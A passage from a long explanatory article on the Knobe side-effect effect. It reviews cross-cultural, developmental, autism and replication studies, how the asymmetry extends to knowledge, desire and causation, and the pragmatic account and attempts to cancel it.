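In the German data, people who called the effect intentional gave more blame or praise than others who read the same version. Knobe's correlation pooled the two versions, so it could not show this directly. Among Germans who read about harm, blame averaged 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 6 for those who called it intentional and 3.7 for those who did not. Among those who read about help, praise averaged 3.9 and 2.3, respectively. The survey asked about blame or praise before intention, which may have encouraged people to make their two answers consistent.

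### Who answers differently

Schmidt-Petri and colleagues used a statistical model to see which people were more likely to give the less common answers. The table shows how five groups differed, in percentage points, from otherwise similar people outside the group. Immigrants are compared with native Germans. A negative figure in the last column means a smaller side-effect effect. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

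| Group | Said the harm was intentional | Said the help was intentional | Difference in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation immigrants | −9.6 | +10.7 | −20.3 |
| People with children under nine | −1.4 | +11.6 | −13.0 |
| Managers | +4.6 | −6.0 | +10.7 |
| Members of a religious community | −5.3 | +1.8 | −7.1 |
| Women | +2.5 | −2.2 | +4.7 |

In these exploratory analyses, the researchers had no strong predictions about who would differ and did not correct for the number of tests they ran. Their model contained 18 terms for people's characteristics and personality traits. Even if none of these were related to the size of the gap, we would expect about one to pass the usual 5% test by chance. A strict correction would lower the threshold from 5% to about 0.3%. Judging by the published standard errors, the differences for immigrants and managers would still pass, but the other three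 would not.

The figure for immigrants is also imprecise because only about 210 of the respondents were first-generation immigrants. The true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 31 points. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues suggest that immigrants may bring different moral norms with them or may have had more trouble with the language. They found no clear difference between natives and the children of immigrants. Trouble with the language would fit the figures well, because people who don't follow a story may answer almost at random, which pulls both percentages towards 50. That would reduce the gap even if immigrants think about intentional action in the same way as natives.

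Managers show a larger gap than average, with the share who call the harm intentional even closer to 100% and the share who call the help intentional even closer to 0%. The researchers suggest that managers may find it easier to imagine themselves in the chairman's position. Managers gave him about as much blame and praise as other people did, so the larger gap doesn't seem to come from judging him more or less harshly.

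All these differences are small compared with the effect of which version of the story people read. After the researchers adjusted for the extra terms, a model that included people's characteristics predicted no better than a model that used only the version each person had read. The Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, were unrelated to judgments of intention. Even for the group with the smallest predicted effect, religious immigrant men with young children, the model predicted that 71% would call the harm intentional and 43% the help. For native German women in management with no religious affiliation, the predictions were 97% and 1%. Few people in the sample belonged to either group, so these predictions are extrapolations and need checking.

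### Hindi speakers and Indians

A result that holds only in English might reflect a quirk of the word "intentionally". Words with a similar use have different origins in other languages. Knobe and Burra trace the French *exprès* to a word for "expression" and the Turkish *bilerek* to a word for "knowledge". They tested the Hindi adverb *jaan-bujhkar*, which comes from *jaan*, "to know". If speakers simply followed the word's root, they would apply it to any effect the chairman knew about.

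Knobe and Burra gave a Hindi translation of the story to 61 people at events held by South Asian student groups at Princeton and Yale. They asked two thirds of them whether the chairman harmed or helped the environment *jaan-bujhkar*, and 75% said yes for the harm but only 14% for the help. They asked the rest whether he knew what would happen, and 80% said yes for the harm and 90% for the help. Readers of the helpful version generally accepted that the chairman knew about the benefit but not that he produced it *jaan-bujhkar*. The asymmetry appears in a word with a different root from *intentionally*, though these were Hindi speakers at American universities and only about 20 people answered each version of the main question.

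People in India may be more willing than Americans to call a good side effect intentional. In four experiments, *Intentional Sin and Accidental Virtue* (2017) compared Indians with US Americans, on the premise that Indians are more likely to regard helping others as a moral duty. According to the psychologist Cory Clark, one of the researchers, about 80% to 85% of people in both countries said the chairman intentionally harmed the environment. But Indians were about five times as likely as Americans to say he intentionally helped it.

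The team found the same pattern in a story about jobs. Indians and Americans gave similar answers when a chairman's decision led to 50 people being fired, but Indians were more inclined to call it intentional when the decision led to 50 people being hired. To check whether Indians were more willing to call any side effect intentional, the researchers tested neutral ones, such as moving team meetings from Tuesday to Wednesday, and found no difference. Indians also thought the helpful chairman deserved more praise than Americans did. This suggests that the usual judgment that helpful side effects are unintentional may depend partly on a local view that people have no duty to help the environment or one another.

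### Samoa and Vanuatu

The widest comparison so far includes two places where the pattern seems to be reversed. In *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*, Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017) told 348 people in nine groups about a leader who approves an agricultural policy for profit and says he doesn't care how it will affect the environment. The leader was a chief executive in some places and a village High Chief in others.

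People in two American groups, in Seoul and among Mexican workers on a coffee plantation in Chiapas were clearly more likely to call a side effect intentional when it was harmful than when it was helpful. All 16 Mexican workers said that the leader harmed the environment intentionally, and none said that he helped it intentionally. The results were weaker and not statistically significant in Costa Rica, in Honduras and among Guatemalan migrants on the same plantation.

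The effect may look weaker in Costa Rica and Guatemala largely because the samples were small. In Costa Rica, nine people read the harmful version and twelve read the helpful one. The 17 Guatemalan workers eventually read both versions, and 13 of them called the harm intentional and the help not intentional. This difference was clear when the researchers compared each worker's two answers, but they could not establish it using only the first story each worker had read.

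In Samoa and Vanuatu, more people called the help intentional than the harm. The difference in people's first answers was statistically significant in Samoa but not in Vanuatu. Villagers in both countries also read both versions. About half of the 73 Samoans gave the same answer both times. Going by the reported percentages, 27 of the others called only the help intentional and 10 showed the usual pattern of calling only the harm intentional. In Vanuatu, more than half gave the same answer twice, and the others split about 18 to 10 in favour of the reversed pattern. Robbins and colleagues report both splits as significant, but 28 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as Vanuatu's nearly one time in five. The usual asymmetry was missing in both places, but the evidence for a reversal is fairly good in Samoa and weak in Vanuatu.

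The leader's rank seems to be part of the reason. Robbins and colleagues told some of the same villagers about an ordinary member of the community who made the same decision. In Samoa, 92% said that a chief helped the environment intentionally, but only 42% said so of a commoner. In Vanuatu the figures were 89% and 56%. Rank made no clear difference to whether villagers called the harm intentional. The title alone did not have this effect on American students, 82% of whom said that a High Chief harmed the environment intentionally and 14% that he helped it intentionally.

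It is less clear why rank matters. Robbins and colleagues had expected villagers to call a commoner's actions intentional more often than a chief's, but when the side effect was helpful, they found the opposite. They now suggest that people in these societies are reluctant to blame a chief and ready to praise him. Another possibility is that villagers assume a chief acts for the good of the village, whatever he says about profit. If so, they would not accept that he is indifferent, and their answers would not be about a side effect in the sense the study intended. Robbins and colleagues acknowledge that ideas about leadership peculiar to the region could explain the reversal.

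Rank affects Americans' judgments too, but in the harmful version. When a co-worker rather than a chief executive approved the policy, the asymmetry remained, but only 53% of American students called the harm intentional, compared with 15% for the help.

### Children

Leslie, Knobe and Cohen (2006), in *Acting Intentionally and the Side-Effect Effect*, used simple stories and toys to test 122 children aged three to six. Children this young should not show the side-effect effect if it comes from adult experience of companies, law or polite conversation. In a typical story, a boy who loves frogs wants to bring one to a girl's house. He knows that it will make her happy (or, in the other version, upset), but he doesn't care. The researchers asked the children whether he made her happy or upset "on purpose".

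Four- and five-year-olds said "on purpose" more often when the girl was upset. Among three-year-olds, 81% said "on purpose" whichever version they had heard. The researchers also asked each child whether the boy cared how the girl would feel, and retold the story if the child got it wrong. Even then, only 27% of the three-year-olds answered correctly, compared with 65% of the four-year-olds and 79% of the five-year-olds. Among the older children, the asymmetry appeared only in those who understood that the boy did not care.

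The effect was smaller in the children than in adults. The correlation between the version people heard and the answer they gave was about 0.31 for the four-year-olds, 0.37 for the five-year-olds and 0.83 for the German adults. It would be 1 if everyone called the bad effect intentional and the good one not intentional.

Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues (2015), in *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust*, noticed a flaw in the frog story. The boy brought the frog "just for himself" when the girl would be happy, but "anyway" when she would be upset. The word "anyway" suggests that he had considered her feelings and gone ahead despite them, so children might have been responding to a difference in his attitude.

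Rakoczy and colleagues removed this difference and tested 54 German children between four and a half and just over five years old. In one of their stories, Anna wants to let a mouse out of its cage to play with it. Her sister warns her that a bunny will get out as well, and that this will make baby Timmy happy in one version and frightened in the other. Anna says she doesn't care what happens with Timmy and opens the cage. The children still called the bad effect intentional more often than the good one, but only about half the time.

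Some of the children heard a version in which Anna's action broke or followed a rule, instead of frightening or pleasing someone. The rule was about whether bunnies may run around the room in "Filla Land". The asymmetry appeared here too, and the researchers found no difference in its size. With 23 children in each of the two main groups, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, but the result suggests that breaking an arbitrary rule can be enough to produce the asymmetry.

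The choice of story also seems to matter. *마음이론과 도덕 판단에서 나타난 부작용 효과* ("The side-effect effect in theory of mind and moral judgment"; 이, 2009) reports five experiments with Koreans. The first stories were about making somebody angry or happy, and neither children nor university students called either effect intentional. When later stories were about harming or helping the environment, adults and five-year-olds showed the usual asymmetry.

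### Autistic adults

Researchers have also tested this effect in autistic people, because many psychologists think autistic people find it harder to work out what others intend. If so, they might rely more on outcomes and show a larger side-effect effect. In an early study by Tiziana Zalla and Marion Leboyer (2011), 20 autistic adults showed the usual asymmetry, but their judgments of intention were less closely related to their judgments of praise and blame than other people's.

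In *Assessing the Knobe Effect in Autistic and Non-Autistic Individuals*, Hernández-Conde and Vicente (2025) tested 99 autistic and 99 non-autistic adults. They used the chairman story and two new stories with the same structure. In one, a mayor installs modern street furniture that will make the city uglier or more beautiful. In the other, a political candidate uses an argument that will give voters a wrong or a right idea of the economy. The table shows the percentage who called each side effect intentional.

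| Story | Autistic adults: bad effect | Autistic adults: good effect | Non-autistic adults: bad effect | Non-autistic adults: good effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 92% | 13% | 82% | 12% |
| Street furniture | 85% | 31% | 65% | 34% |
| Economy | 87% | 53% | 74% | 26% |

Both groups showed the asymmetry in all three stories. Hernández-Conde and Vicente conclude that it is stronger in autistic people, but the evidence for this is weak. About 50 people read each version, too few to distinguish the gaps of 79 and 70 points in the environment story. In the economy story, the autistic group had the smaller gap. The groups also differed in language and background. The autistic participants were native English speakers on a paid survey website, while the others were students and professors at Spanish universities, for most of whom English was a second language.

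In the street-furniture story, only 27% of the autistic participants who read that the city became uglier thought that the mayor had acted wrongly, yet 85% said that he had made it uglier intentionally. Zalla and Leboyer had found a similar gap between the two judgments with the environment story, but Hernández-Conde and Vicente found almost no difference between the groups with that story. People can evidently call a bad side effect intentional without condemning the decision that led to it.

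Gender may matter more than is apparent from the group averages. Only 27% of the non-autistic men called the uglier city intentional, and they showed no asymmetry for that story. Women in both groups showed the asymmetry in every story. The researchers ran this comparison after seeing their data, and it included just 32 non-autistic men across two versions, so it only modestly supports the small gender difference in the German survey.

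### One story, many times

Many well-known findings in psychology have failed to replicate, so Cova, Strickland and colleagues (2021) tested findings from experimental philosophy in *Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*. Twenty teams in eight countries attempted direct replications of 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015, following the original materials and methods as closely as possible. About 70% of the studies replicated successfully, judged by statistical significance, the replicating team's own opinion and the size of the effect. The researchers thought one might have expected about 35%, based on a similar project in psychology.

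A field's overall replication success rate does not show that any particular result in it is reliable. *Intentional action in folk psychology*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replication attempts, lists Knobe's second 2003 paper, which includes the lucky rifle shots, as one of the successes.

The strongest evidence for the side-effect effect comes from the story of a chairman whose profitable programme affects the environment. Repeating that story with thousands of Germans gives a very precise estimate of how people respond to it, but that estimate doesn't automatically apply to other stories. The direction of the effect has held up much better than its size. The gap is 83 points in the chairman story, 38 when the decision-maker is an American co-worker and 31 when non-autistic adults read about ugly street furniture.

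Every large group has also included people who answer differently from the majority. Some may think that foreseeing an effect is always enough to make it intentional, or never enough. Others may have misread the story. Hernández-Conde and Vicente explained to 39 adults the difference between a side effect and a means, with an example of each, and then asked them to classify the outcomes in 12 stories. They got 24% of the answers wrong. In one story, a mayor diverts a river to beautify the city, dismisses a warning that heavy rain might cause floods, and sees the city flood a year later. Nearly a quarter of the readers called the flood a means to an end.

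## The same asymmetry in knowledge, desire, causation and acting in order to

The experiments so far asked whether the chairman harmed or helped the environment *intentionally*. If the moral difference between the two versions affected only that answer, the side-effect effect might be peculiar to the word "intentionally". Knobe (2010), in *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, treats this as a serious objection to his own view. The objection is that good theories of deciding, wanting and causing give no role to morality, so the concept of intentional action probably gives it none either. He and other researchers tested this by telling people the same kind of story and changing the question.

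### "Intentionally", "intended" and "intention"

Knobe and Burra report a 2004 experiment in which Knobe asked each reader of the chairman story either whether the chairman harmed (or helped) the environment intentionally, or whether it was his intention to harm (or help) it. When the question used "intentionally", 87% said yes to harm and 20% said yes to help, similar to the results of the Manhattan park experiment. When it used "intention", 29% said yes to harm and nobody said yes to help.

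People seem to apply the verb "intended" less readily than the adverb "intentionally" but more readily than the noun "intention". *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment* (Pettit and Knobe, 2009) describes a study by the philosopher Hugh McCann that used only the harmful version. In it, 64% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, 42% that he intended to harm it, and 27% that harming it was his intention.

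When McCann put "intentionally" and "intention" on the same questionnaire, the gap between the answers grew, although people might be expected to answer two such similar questions consistently. 80% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and only 12% that it was his intention, so at least 68% must have said yes to the first question and no to the second. This is good evidence that individual people distinguish the two words. It may exaggerate how much they do so in ordinary talk, because people who see two nearly identical questions side by side will look for a difference between them, and may then read "intention" more strictly as "purpose".

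In percentage points, the asymmetry shrinks from 67 to 29 when the noun replaces the adverb. That comparison is slightly misleading, because the noun's figure for help is 0%, which limits how large its gap can be. Odds, the number of yes answers for each no, are less affected by this limit. For "intentionally", the odds are 0.25 for help and about 6.7 for harm, roughly 27 times as high. For "intention", the odds for harm are about 0.41. If the true figure for help were 1% instead of zero, the odds for harm would be about 40 times the odds for help. The noun clearly makes people less willing to say yes, but the experiment does not establish that it makes them less sensitive to whether the effect is bad.

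The difference is very consistent in direction for the verb "intend". According to Pettit and Knobe, Cushman (2007) wrote 21 stories about side effects, each with a morally good and a morally bad version. In all 21, readers agreed more strongly that the agent intended the side effect when it was bad. If either direction were equally likely, that would happen about once in two million tries. But the difference can be too small to change the usual answer. Knobe notes that people on the whole disagree that the chairman "intended" to harm the environment and also that he "intended" to help it, though they disagree less firmly about harm.

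Knobe and Burra suspect that the two words are only superficially alike, which would explain why people apply them differently. They support this by comparing "intentionally" with other adverbs. Words such as "lovingly" and "lustfully" describe the manner of someone who has the feeling, so a man who applies for a restaurant job because he lusts after a waitress does not fill in the form lustfully. "Intentionally" doesn't describe a manner, because a person can knock over a vase intentionally while doing everything possible to make it look like an accident.

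This argument is weaker than it seems. "Knowingly" does not describe a manner either, since a dealer can knowingly sell a stolen watch while appearing innocent, yet the word is clearly about knowledge. Knobe and Burra did not expect the point to persuade anyone on its own, which is partly why they turned to Hindi.

Bratman's account connects "intentional" with "intention" by tying every intentional action to *some* intention. The chairman intends to start the programme, and that intention could make his harming the environment intentional. But he has the same intention when the programme helps the environment, so something else must explain why people don't call the help intentional.

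### Deciding, favouring and wanting

Pettit and Knobe suspected that moral judgment affects every concept that involves holding or displaying a positive attitude towards an outcome. They gave the chairman story to 37 undergraduates in philosophy classes at the University of North Carolina and asked them to rate, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), the claim that the chairman "decided" to harm, or help, the environment. The average rating was 4.6 for harm and 2.7 for help.

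The observed gap of 1.9 points is large, but with so few students the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.5 points. The experiment is evidence of a difference, but it doesn't measure the size of that difference precisely.

For "advocated" and "in favour of", 62 students read a different story. The assistant manager of a coffee chain speaks forcefully for a new way of preparing coffee. In the harmful version, she knows it will mean more work for the employees and make them very unhappy. In the helpful version, she knows it will mean less work and make them very happy. In both, she says the effect on employees should not concern the meeting and profit should be the goal.

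On average, students rated the claim that she advocated making the employees do more work at 4.1 and the claim that she advocated making them do less at 2.8. With "in favour of" in place of "advocated", the averages were 3.8 and 2.6. Across both wordings, the true gap could be from about 0.1 to 2.4 points.

Part of this gap may come from the verb "make". We talk about *making* people do more work but usually about *letting* them do less, so "in favour of making the employees do less work" is odd to agree with, regardless of one's view of the assistant manager. The sentences about the chairman do not have this problem.

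David Tannenbaum, Peter Ditto and David Pizarro (2007) found a difference when they asked whether the chairman had a "desire" to harm or help the environment, though he seems to express neither desire. On a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 3.4 for harm and 1.6 for help. Readers leaned towards no in both versions, but much more firmly when the effect was good.

This result suggests that readers do not see the chairman as equally indifferent in both stories. They may call the harm intentional partly because they think he wanted it a little. Or their disapproval may separately make them more willing to say that he wanted the harm and that he caused it intentionally. The averages for two groups of readers cannot show which explanation is correct.

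Pettit and Knobe argue that a bad side effect makes people more willing to apply all these words, not just "intentionally", and a good one makes them less willing. When a side effect is morally neutral, people's answers about "intentionally" fall near the midpoint between agreement and disagreement, so a bad side effect moves them to agreement and a good one to disagreement. Their answers about "desire" start well on the side of disagreement, so the same shifts leave them disagreeing in both cases.

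On this view, researchers should look at the gap between the two versions, not at whether each average falls above or below the midpoint. This is a sensible way to test whether moral judgment has any influence. But the midpoint also matters to people who have to act on the answer, such as jurors, who will still acquit if their view moves only from "certainly not" to "probably not".

The starting point for "intentionally" may also be below the middle. In *Normativity in Action*, Hindriks cites Nadelhoffer's story about a hunter who shoots a deer, knowing that the noise will scare away an eagle and not caring. Only 35% said he intentionally caused the eagle to fly away. If that figure is typical of neutral side effects, the bad version of the chairman story moves people's answers much further than the good version does.

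### Did he know it would happen?

In both chairman stories, the vice-president predicts the effect equally clearly and is right, so one would expect readers to agree that the chairman knew it would happen.

James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter (2010) asked several hundred undergraduates whether the chairman knew, on a scale from −3 ("the chairman didn't know") to 3 ("the chairman knew"). The average answer was 2.25 for harm and 0.91 for help. About 68% chose the highest point for harm and about 36% for help. Researchers call this difference the epistemic side-effect effect, where "epistemic" means "to do with knowledge".

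Harming the environment might be easier than helping it, in which case the vice-president's warning would deserve more trust than his promise. Beebe and Jensen (2012), in *Surprising connections between knowledge and action*, tested this by describing the chance of harm as only slight and the chance of help as very strong. Readers were still more inclined to say that the chairman knew about the harm. The asymmetry also appeared in a story about a film studio whose new policy makes its films artistically worse or better. In another story, a company's reorganisation breaks or complies with a racial identification law in Nazi Germany. Readers were more inclined to say that the chief executive knew the changes would break the law than that the chief executive knew they would comply with it, although breaking it was morally better.

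Maćkiewicz, Kuś and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Side-Effect Effect*, combined 98 comparisons involving 12,568 people. They measured the effect by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. The estimate was 0.64 overall and 0.85 for the 16 comparisons closest to the original story. The equivalent figure for Knobe's 2003 experiment on "intentionally" is 1.53. Knowledge judgments therefore show the asymmetry, but it appears to be about half as large.

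Even these estimates may be somewhat high. A few small studies had reported very large effects, and allowing for missing studies with weaker results lowered the overall figure to 0.52 and the figure for close replications to 0.66. Results also varied between studies much more than chance would explain, and the researchers could not account for most of that variation.

In 16 of the comparisons, the question was about the knowledge of an observer of the events. The average effect was only 0.31, but it did not disappear. An observer is not to blame for the harm, so a wish to blame the person whose knowledge is being judged cannot fully explain the knowledge gap.

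The gap between harm and help is larger for belief than for knowledge. Kneer (2017), in *Perspective and Epistemic State Ascriptions*, rewrote the chairman as the head of a small company that prints film posters and is considering a cheaper printing technique. Among the 137 people who judged him from an outside perspective, agreement that he *believed* the technique would harm the environment averaged 6.0 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for help. Among another 127 who were asked what he *knew*, the averages were 6.4 for harm and 5.7 for help.

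These figures are strange if knowing something includes believing it, as most philosophers have thought. In the helpful version, readers largely agreed that the poster-maker, Smith, knew the technique would help the environment, but were undecided about whether he believed it. The wording of the question may explain the difference. Kneer asked whether people agreed with a local newspaper that Smith "believed the new printing technique would help the environment". Readers could have taken this as the newspaper's explanation of why he chose the technique, and he did not choose it for that reason.

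Kneer also asked some people to imagine themselves as the head of the company. To help them imagine the role, he first had them make two business decisions, about hiring ten people and buying a factory in Australia. In this group the belief gap fell from 2.1 points to 1.0, while the knowledge gap hardly changed.

In a second story, a corporate restructuring lowers or raises sales in New Jersey, which few people would consider a moral matter. Belief ratings averaged 5.8 for the fall and 3.4 for the rise when people judged from outside, but 5.0 and 4.6 when they took the manager's place, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowledge ratings still showed the asymmetry from both points of view, although only 19% of those asked about knowledge blamed anyone for the fall in sales. The epistemic effect evidently does not require moral wrongdoing, though Maćkiewicz and colleagues found that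 it tends to be larger when a moral norm is involved.

The knowledge gap probably explains some of the gap in judgments of intentional action, but not most of it. Readers who doubt that the chairman foresaw the benefit have good reason to deny that he helped intentionally, since for them the helpful version isn't a proper side-effect story. But readers of that version lean clearly towards saying that he knew, as Knobe and Burra's Hindi speakers did.

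### "In order to", and outcomes that really are means

The harm to the environment does not increase the chairman's profits, so it should be wrong to say that he harmed the environment in order to increase them.

Yet Knobe reports that people accept this description of the harmful version, while they reject the claim that he helped the environment in order to increase profits. They also accept that he increased profits by harming the environment, but not that he increased them by helping it.

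"In order to" normally connects a means to a goal, and "by" connects a goal to a means. The chairman started the programme in order to increase profits, and he increased profits by starting the programme, but neither sentence works the other way round. Philosophers sometimes draw these relations as a tree. Starting the programme is at the bottom, and separate branches lead up from it to higher profits and to the effect on the environment. Knobe suggests that when people consider the effect wrong, they redraw the tree and merge harming the environment with starting the programme, so that "harming the environment" becomes another name for what he did to make money.

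There may be a simpler explanation for "in order to". A neighbour could complain that a van driver "woke the whole lane in order to catch a ferry" without meaning that the noise helped her catch it. The complaint is that she was willing to disturb other people to get what she wanted. "She cheered up the whole lane in order to catch a ferry" can't be read this way, because cheering people up doesn't harm them. People who accept the sentence about harm may therefore mean that the chairman was willing to cause harm to get what he wanted. This explanation works less well for "by", since "she caught the ferry by waking the whole lane" does sound like a description of how she caught it.

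If people sometimes describe harmful side effects as means, a further question is how they judge outcomes that really are means. For example, one company might be able to raise its profits only by cleaning up a river, and another only by fouling it. Both would have a reason to want the outcome, and the five-component model would count the cleaning and the fouling as equally intentional.

Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017), in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, report that Cova and Naar (2012) also found the asymmetry with good and bad means. This result is harder for the model to explain than the chairman's harm. A special exception that people make for harmful side effects can't explain it, because in these cases the agent acts to bring about both the good outcome and the bad one.

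The result also fits awkwardly with Pettit and Knobe's account. They hold that moral judgment makes almost no difference when somebody wants an outcome, acts in order to achieve it and succeeds as planned. Something done as a means nearly fits that description, though people may not want a means in the way they want a goal. There is some case for saying that a chairman who cleans up a river purely for money helped the river intentionally, but some readers may not call it intentional because he deserves so little credit.

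### Two people take a pen

The question of who caused something does not seem to concern anyone's mind. Knobe describes an experiment he and Ben Fraser published in 2008, which used a story set in a university philosophy department. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take pens, despite repeated emails reminding the professors of the rule. One Monday morning, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist has to write down an important message and finds no pens left.

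Most people said that the professor caused the problem and that the assistant did not. Yet each had taken one pen, and the receptionist would have had one to write with if either had left theirs.

The chairman experiment compares one agent across two stories, one with a bad outcome and one with a good outcome. This experiment compares two agents in a single story with one bad outcome, and only the professor breaks a rule. Nothing in the story suggests that either agent foresaw the shortage, so it is not a side effect. The experiment shows that a judgment about wrongdoing can affect people's answers even when nobody's foresight or indifference is in question.

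People tend to pick unusual events as causes, but that doesn't seem to explain why the professor's behaviour stands out. The story says that professors typically take pens. Knobe also cites a follow-up by Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby (2009), who told readers that professors always take pens and assistants never do, and still found the same basic pattern.

An ambiguity in the question is harder to rule out. "Who caused the problem?" can mean "Who is at fault?", and the professor is the obvious answer to that. Some readers may have answered the question about fault while knowing that the assistant contributed just as much to the problem by taking a pen.

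Knobe describes a related result from Cushman and colleagues (2008) about whether a doctor *ended* a patient's life or *allowed* it to end. Dr Bennett disconnects an unconscious homeless man from a respirator. The man will die without it and would live two weeks at most with it. In one version the doctor thinks the poor man should die with dignity, and in the other he thinks a "bum" is wasting his valuable time. Readers tended to say that the kinder doctor allowed the man's life to end and that the contemptuous one ended it, although both did the same thing and hoped he would die.

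Researchers disagree about whether all these results need the same explanation. Hindriks argues that they do not, because deciding and favouring are part of the agent's frame of mind, whereas causing is not.

### Which wordings change least

The last column of the table gives each gap as a share of the largest gap possible on that scale, which is 6 points on a seven-point scale. This makes the rows easier to compare, but a yes/no question and a scale are still not equivalent, because a yes/no question records a slight leaning towards yes as a full yes, while on a scale it moves the average only a little.

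| Wording | Answers | Harm | Help | Gap | Share of possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "intentionally" | yes/no | 87% | 20% | 67 points | 67% |
| "his intention" | yes/no | 29% | 0% | 29 points | 29% |
| "believed" (poster company) | 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 35% |
| "decided" | 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 32% |
| "had a desire" | 1 to 7 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 30% |
| "knew" | −3 to 3 | 2.25 | 0.91 | 1.34 | 22% |
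| "advocated" (coffee chain) | 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 22% |
| "in favour of" (coffee chain) | 1 to 7 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 20% |
| "knew" (poster company) | 1 to 7 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 0.7 | 12% |
| "in order to" | accept or reject | accepted | rejected | – | – |
| "caused" (pens) | agree or disagree | professor: agreed | assistant: disagreed | – | – |

"Knew" has the smallest gap of any wording in the table, at 12% in the poster story, though the gap is nearly twice as large in the original chairman story. The "intention" question has a much smaller gap than the other yes/no question, but its figure for help was already as low as possible, which may have limited the gap.

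Readers tend to say that the chairman knew what would happen and that it was not his intention, whether he harmed the environment or helped it. But they tend to agree with statements that use "intentionally", "decided" or "in order to" when the effect is harmful and disagree when it is helpful.

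## Do people mean it literally? Attempts to make the effect disappear

In 2004 the philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that many people who call the chairman's harm to the environment intentional do not really believe it was. On their view, people call it intentional because saying it wasn't would sound like excusing him. This is the pragmatic account, named after pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words.

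### What a denial suggests

Suppose a neighbour asks the ferry driver whether she woke people on the lane intentionally, and she says no. This may be true, since she was only trying to reach the harbour. But the neighbour asked to find out whether to be angry with her, so he also hears "don't blame me". The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of implied message a conversational implicature. A speaker can usually cancel one without contradicting herself, as the driver would by saying, "No, but I knew I would, and you have every right to be angry."

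People who read the chairman story in a park can't add anything to their answer. As Knobe presents Adams and Steadman's argument, they answer "yes" to avoid wrongly suggesting that the chairman is not to blame. Cova, in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, describes a slightly different version, in which people use "intentionally" to imply that he deserves blame. In both versions, the answer is a poor guide to what people think about the chairman's intentions.

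Readers of the helpful version don't face this difficulty. Saying that the chairman didn't help intentionally suggests that he deserves no credit, and most of them think he deserves very little, so they can say what they believe.

If the pragmatic account is right, the 2003 experiment does not refute the five-component model. People could share a concept on which no side effect is intentional, apply it honestly in the help case, and depart from it in the harm case. The account also differs from the idea that anger distorts people's judgment. If anger leads readers to believe that the chairman meant to do harm, their answer is sincere, though perhaps mistaken. On the pragmatic account, readers are not mistaken about the chairman and would answer differently if they had a better way to express themselves.

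### A question without the word "intentionally"

Knobe accepted that his first experiments could not rule this out. He wanted to find out whether people regard something as intentional without asking them to use the word, so he used explanations that give a person's reasons. If somebody trips on the way to the refrigerator, it sounds wrong to say that he "tripped in order to get a beer", because he didn't trip intentionally. So someone who accepts an "in order to" sentence seems to regard the action as intentional.

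This was the purpose of his "in order to" question about the chairman, which he asked 77 people in a Manhattan park. On a scale from −3 ("sounds wrong") to +3 ("sounds right"), the average rating was +0.6 for the harm case and −1 for the help case. The true difference is probably between 0.4 and 2.8 points.

Readers seem to have disagreed sharply about both sentences. The published test result implies that their answers were widely spread, with many near the ends of the scale, so the average of +0.6 for the sentence about harm probably doesn't reflect lukewarm acceptance by most readers. If everyone had chosen an end point, 60% would have said that the sentence about harm sounded right, and a third would have said so of the sentence about help.

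Knobe argued that people have no pragmatic reason to avoid saying that a sentence sounds wrong, because saying so doesn't excuse anybody. But if readers take the sentence about harm as a complaint about the chairman's priorities, those who share the complaint may not want to say that the sentence sounds wrong. Adams and Steadman replied in the same year that the effect was still pragmatic.

The asymmetry for "knew" doesn't settle the matter either. "He didn't know" is an even better excuse than "he didn't do it intentionally", so a reader who is reluctant to excuse the chairman has at least as much reason to insist that he knew as to insist that he acted intentionally.

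### Other ways to blame the chairman

A more direct test is to give people another way to blame the chairman. If they say "intentionally" only because they can't blame him without it, they should now answer literally and deny that he harmed the environment intentionally. The harmful and helpful versions should then produce similar answers.

The German household survey came close to testing this, because people rated the chairman's blame before answering the question about intention. Nine in ten still called the harm intentional. A defender of the pragmatic account could reply that people who had just given a high blame rating might seem to take it back if they then answered "no".

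Adams and Steadman (2007) and Nichols and Ulatowski (2007) also tried and failed to make the effect disappear. In *How to cancel the Knobe effect* (2021), Lindauer and Southwood thought these attempts had failed because they did not let people condemn the chairman strongly enough. They wrote a sentence saying that he did not harm the environment intentionally, but that he harmed it knowingly, was morally responsible and should be blamed.

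One group read the harmful version and rated their agreement with this long sentence on a seven-point scale. A second group read the harmful version and a third read the helpful version, and both rated only the simple statement that the chairman didn't intentionally harm (or help) the environment. The simple statements produced the usual asymmetry, with more agreement in the helpful version. But agreement with the long sentence did not differ significantly from agreement that the chairman didn't intentionally help the environment. Lindauer and Southwood concluded that strong enough condemnation cancels the effect, as the pragmatic account implies.

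### Agreeing with a sentence and agreeing with its parts

This conclusion depends on the assumption that people who agreed with the long sentence agreed with its first clause. Logically, they would have to, because "A and B" is true only if A and B are both true, and "but" works like "and" in this respect. But a rating of agreement is less strict. Most people would probably say they agreed with a newspaper article even if they thought one sentence in it was false.

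Suppose a reader is sure that the chairman acted knowingly, was responsible and should be blamed, and would rate each of those claims at +3. She also thinks he harmed the environment intentionally, so she would rate the denial at −2. If her rating of the whole sentence is roughly the average of these four ratings, it will be about +1.75, which counts as agreement even though the sentence begins by denying something she believes.

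The pragmatic account also gives a reason to distrust the result. Lindauer and Southwood's readers rated only one sentence, and disagreeing with it would have sounded like saying the chairman should not be blamed. If people say "intentionally" to avoid giving that impression, they might accept "not intentionally" for the same reason.

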